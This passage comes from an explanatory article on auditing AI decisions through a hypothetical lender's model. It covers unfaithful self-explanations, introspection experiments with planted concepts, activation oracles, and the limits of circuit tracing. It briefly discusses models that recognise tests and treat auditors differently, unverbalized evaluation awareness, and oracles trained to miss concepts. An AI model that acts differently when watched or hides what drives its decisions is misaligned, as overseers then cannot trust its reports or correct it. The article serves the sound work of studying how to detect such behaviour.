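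The researchers then asked the model for the same sum in a conversation, and asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced how it had computed the sum this time, they found that it had used the same internal features as before.

Claude's explanation is fabricated but not necessarily a lie. The researchers suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, and learns to add by a different process. Queries could not have revealed the mismatch, because a second model could give the same answers and the same explanation while actually carrying the 1. The explanation would be true of that model but not of Claude, and both would pass a simulatability test, because anyone who read the explanation could predict the sums.

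The study also found behaviour that an auditor would be unlikely to think of testing. The model's internal feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when it completed an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was apparently adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, to predict a publication year of 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

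### Training a model to describe itself

Researchers can use the results of such interventions to train better explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to predict the results of two kinds of experiment on the original. In the first, activation patching, they ran the original on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its internal values with those it produced for "Rome is the capital of". In the second, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. The copy had to predict whether the original's answer would change, and to what.

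| Predictions entirely correct | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, without this training | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen | 54% | 58% |
| Copy of Qwen, trained to explain Qwen | 64% | 83% |

The copy beat the other model by 10 and 25 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found an advantage of only 1.7 to 4.3 points for self-explanations, though they measured it differently and without this kind of training. The advantage may come from similarity between models rather than self-knowledge, because two models closely related to Llama 3.1 8B described its internal features about as well as its own copy did.

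This training doesn't change the original model, so a lender that used the method would issue explanations written by a second model. Li and colleagues say people should always check such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with their own descriptions, distinguishes descriptions of internal mechanisms from descriptions of behaviour. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions of behaviour. They invented preferences for 100 characters, who each chose between two options of one type, such as flats or refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of the characters' choices without showing them the weights,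 then asked the models in separate sessions how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Training on correct reports also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose a certain way may simply have taught the models to describe themselves that way too.

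Reported weights can correlate highly with a model's actual weights even when the one that matters most is wrong. Suppose a lender's model gives weights of 80 to income, 60 to savings, 40 to length of employment, −60 to debts and 30 to being a man. If the reported weights were all correct except for a 0 on being a man, the correlation would still be 0.97.

### Planting a state and asking about it

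To test whether a model can report its own internal state, researchers need to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted a known state into a model. He recorded the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, when someone asked it about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations during a conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

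Lindsey counted a trial as successful only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the word, and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions. The Claude models Anthropic had released to the public made no false reports in 100 trials without a planted concept. The planted concepts did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to answer yes does not alone explain its successes.

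The results depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But just 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the concept. He also warns that models may invent other details they give about a planted concept, such as how it feels.

Later studies of other models found similar abilities and new weaknesses:

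- *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) planted 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model. Neither made a false report in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), but they often detected a planted concept and named the wrong one.
- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) planted 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, 100 times each. The model detected them 38.2% of the time on average. It noticed 55 of the concepts, such as garlic and thunderstorms, in at least 90% of trials, and never noticed 63 others, including irony and pillows.
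- *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B was right in 75.2% of cases with one prompt. Adding a document that favoured the idea of introspection cut this to 37.9%, largely because false reports rose to 97%.

A model's report that it detects no planted concept is therefore weak evidence that none was planted, because the model may be unable to detect that particular concept. A positive report is stronger evidence if the same prompt produces few false positives in control trials. The provider usually writes part of the prompt, so the auditor would need to know the full text. These experiments also did not test whether a model can report why it made a decision. A model could detect a planted concept of gender but be unable to identify gender as the reason it rejected A.

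### Asking a second model to read the activations

An auditor can also question an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses one to check whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The paper uses both orderings of the two options, in case the oracle favours the last one it reads.

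An auditor could ask an oracle whether the lender's language model had registered that A is a woman. A correct yes would show that the model encodes her gender, but not that it used her gender to decide. To test whether it did, the auditor would have to change the activations and see whether the decision changed.

The oracle's answer may also be wrong. It might be based on the surrounding text instead of the activations, so *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests for this by giving oracles activations from the same words in different contexts and checking whether their answers differ. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can make an oracle miss particular concepts. An auditor who relied on an oracle supplied by the lender could therefore miss gender altogether.

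An oracle's answers come with no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence, using models that had learned a secret word but never wrote it. If the auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones. This method would suit an auditor who already suspects particular features, such as gender or marital status.

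Another approach trains one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction suggests that the description kept the important information. However, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) examines how such descriptions can still contain invented details and argues that reconstructing single activations misses some information.

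### Why internal evidence can mislead

Interventions can push a model into states it would never reach in normal use. When Lindsey planted concepts too strongly, Claude lost track of the question or produced garbled text, and he says it is unclear how even the successful trials relate to natural conditions. In some of their other case studies, Anthropic's circuit researchers had to push internal features far beyond their normal activity to get a clear effect. If a strong intervention reverses A's rejection, it shows that the feature can affect the decision, but not how much it affected hers.

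Several accounts of a mechanism can also fit the same evidence. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes MIT research that found language models represent numbers as helices and add them by rotating the helices. Anthropic's researchers consider this broadly compatible with their own account, but some of the internal features they found don't fit the helix account.

Another problem is that the replacement network is itself a surrogate, so it can produce the same results as the original by different steps. When the researchers made equivalent changes to both networks, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers.

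The researchers' graphs are also incomplete. They do not explain why a model pays attention to some earlier words and not others. For example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced its answer to an internal feature that responds to text following "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. For one deliberately garbled request, almost everything in the relevant part of the graph was unexplained error. So even if a graph of A's rejection contained no internal feature for gender, gender could still have played a part.

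Few outsiders can examine the internals of the most widely used commercial models, because the companies keep the weights private. A lender that rents a language model from an AI company, for example, may not have the weights to show an auditor. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for popular models with public weights. It produces attribution graphs, which partly trace the steps a model took to reach an output.

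### What temporary access could settle

Suppose a regulator lets an auditor examine the lender's model and code for a week. What the auditor could add to the results of queries depends on the question:

| Question | Queries alone | Weights and code |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model ever use gender? | One incoherent pair proves that it does, but proving that it doesn't means trying every input | A solver can prove either answer for some types of model |
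| Is B's list of reasons complete? | The auditor must try every combination of changes | A solver can compute the list for some types of model |
| Does the model treat auditors differently? | The auditor needs genuine past decisions for comparison | The auditor can look for code that recognises tests, and rerun past applications |
| Do the explanations depend on the model? | The auditor can only compare them with decisions | The auditor can scramble the weights and see whether the explanations change |
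| How does the model reach its decisions? | No query can distinguish programs that compute the same function | The auditor can read a short program, but can trace only parts of a language model |

The questions in the first two rows concern the model's function, so an auditor with unlimited queries could answer both. Access to the internals makes answering them practical, at least for models such as the boosted trees for which programs have listed every reason in seconds or minutes. Even unlimited queries would not be enough to answer the question in the last row.

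If the lender uses a language model, access to its internals would also help the auditor test for indirect clues to gender. The model might infer A's gender from her first name or a women's college on her application, so it could still reject her if only the gender entry were changed. An auditor with the weights could look for internal features that respond to all of these clues, suppress them together and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the auditor would have reason to edit all the clues in the application and query the model normally. If it doesn't, the model might still represent gender somewhere the auditor hasn't looked.

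The lender could replace the model after the auditor leaves, so the auditor should first compute a cryptographic commitment to the weights and keep it. The lender could later prove that a particular decision came from the same weights without disclosing them again, though such proofs are still slow for large language models.
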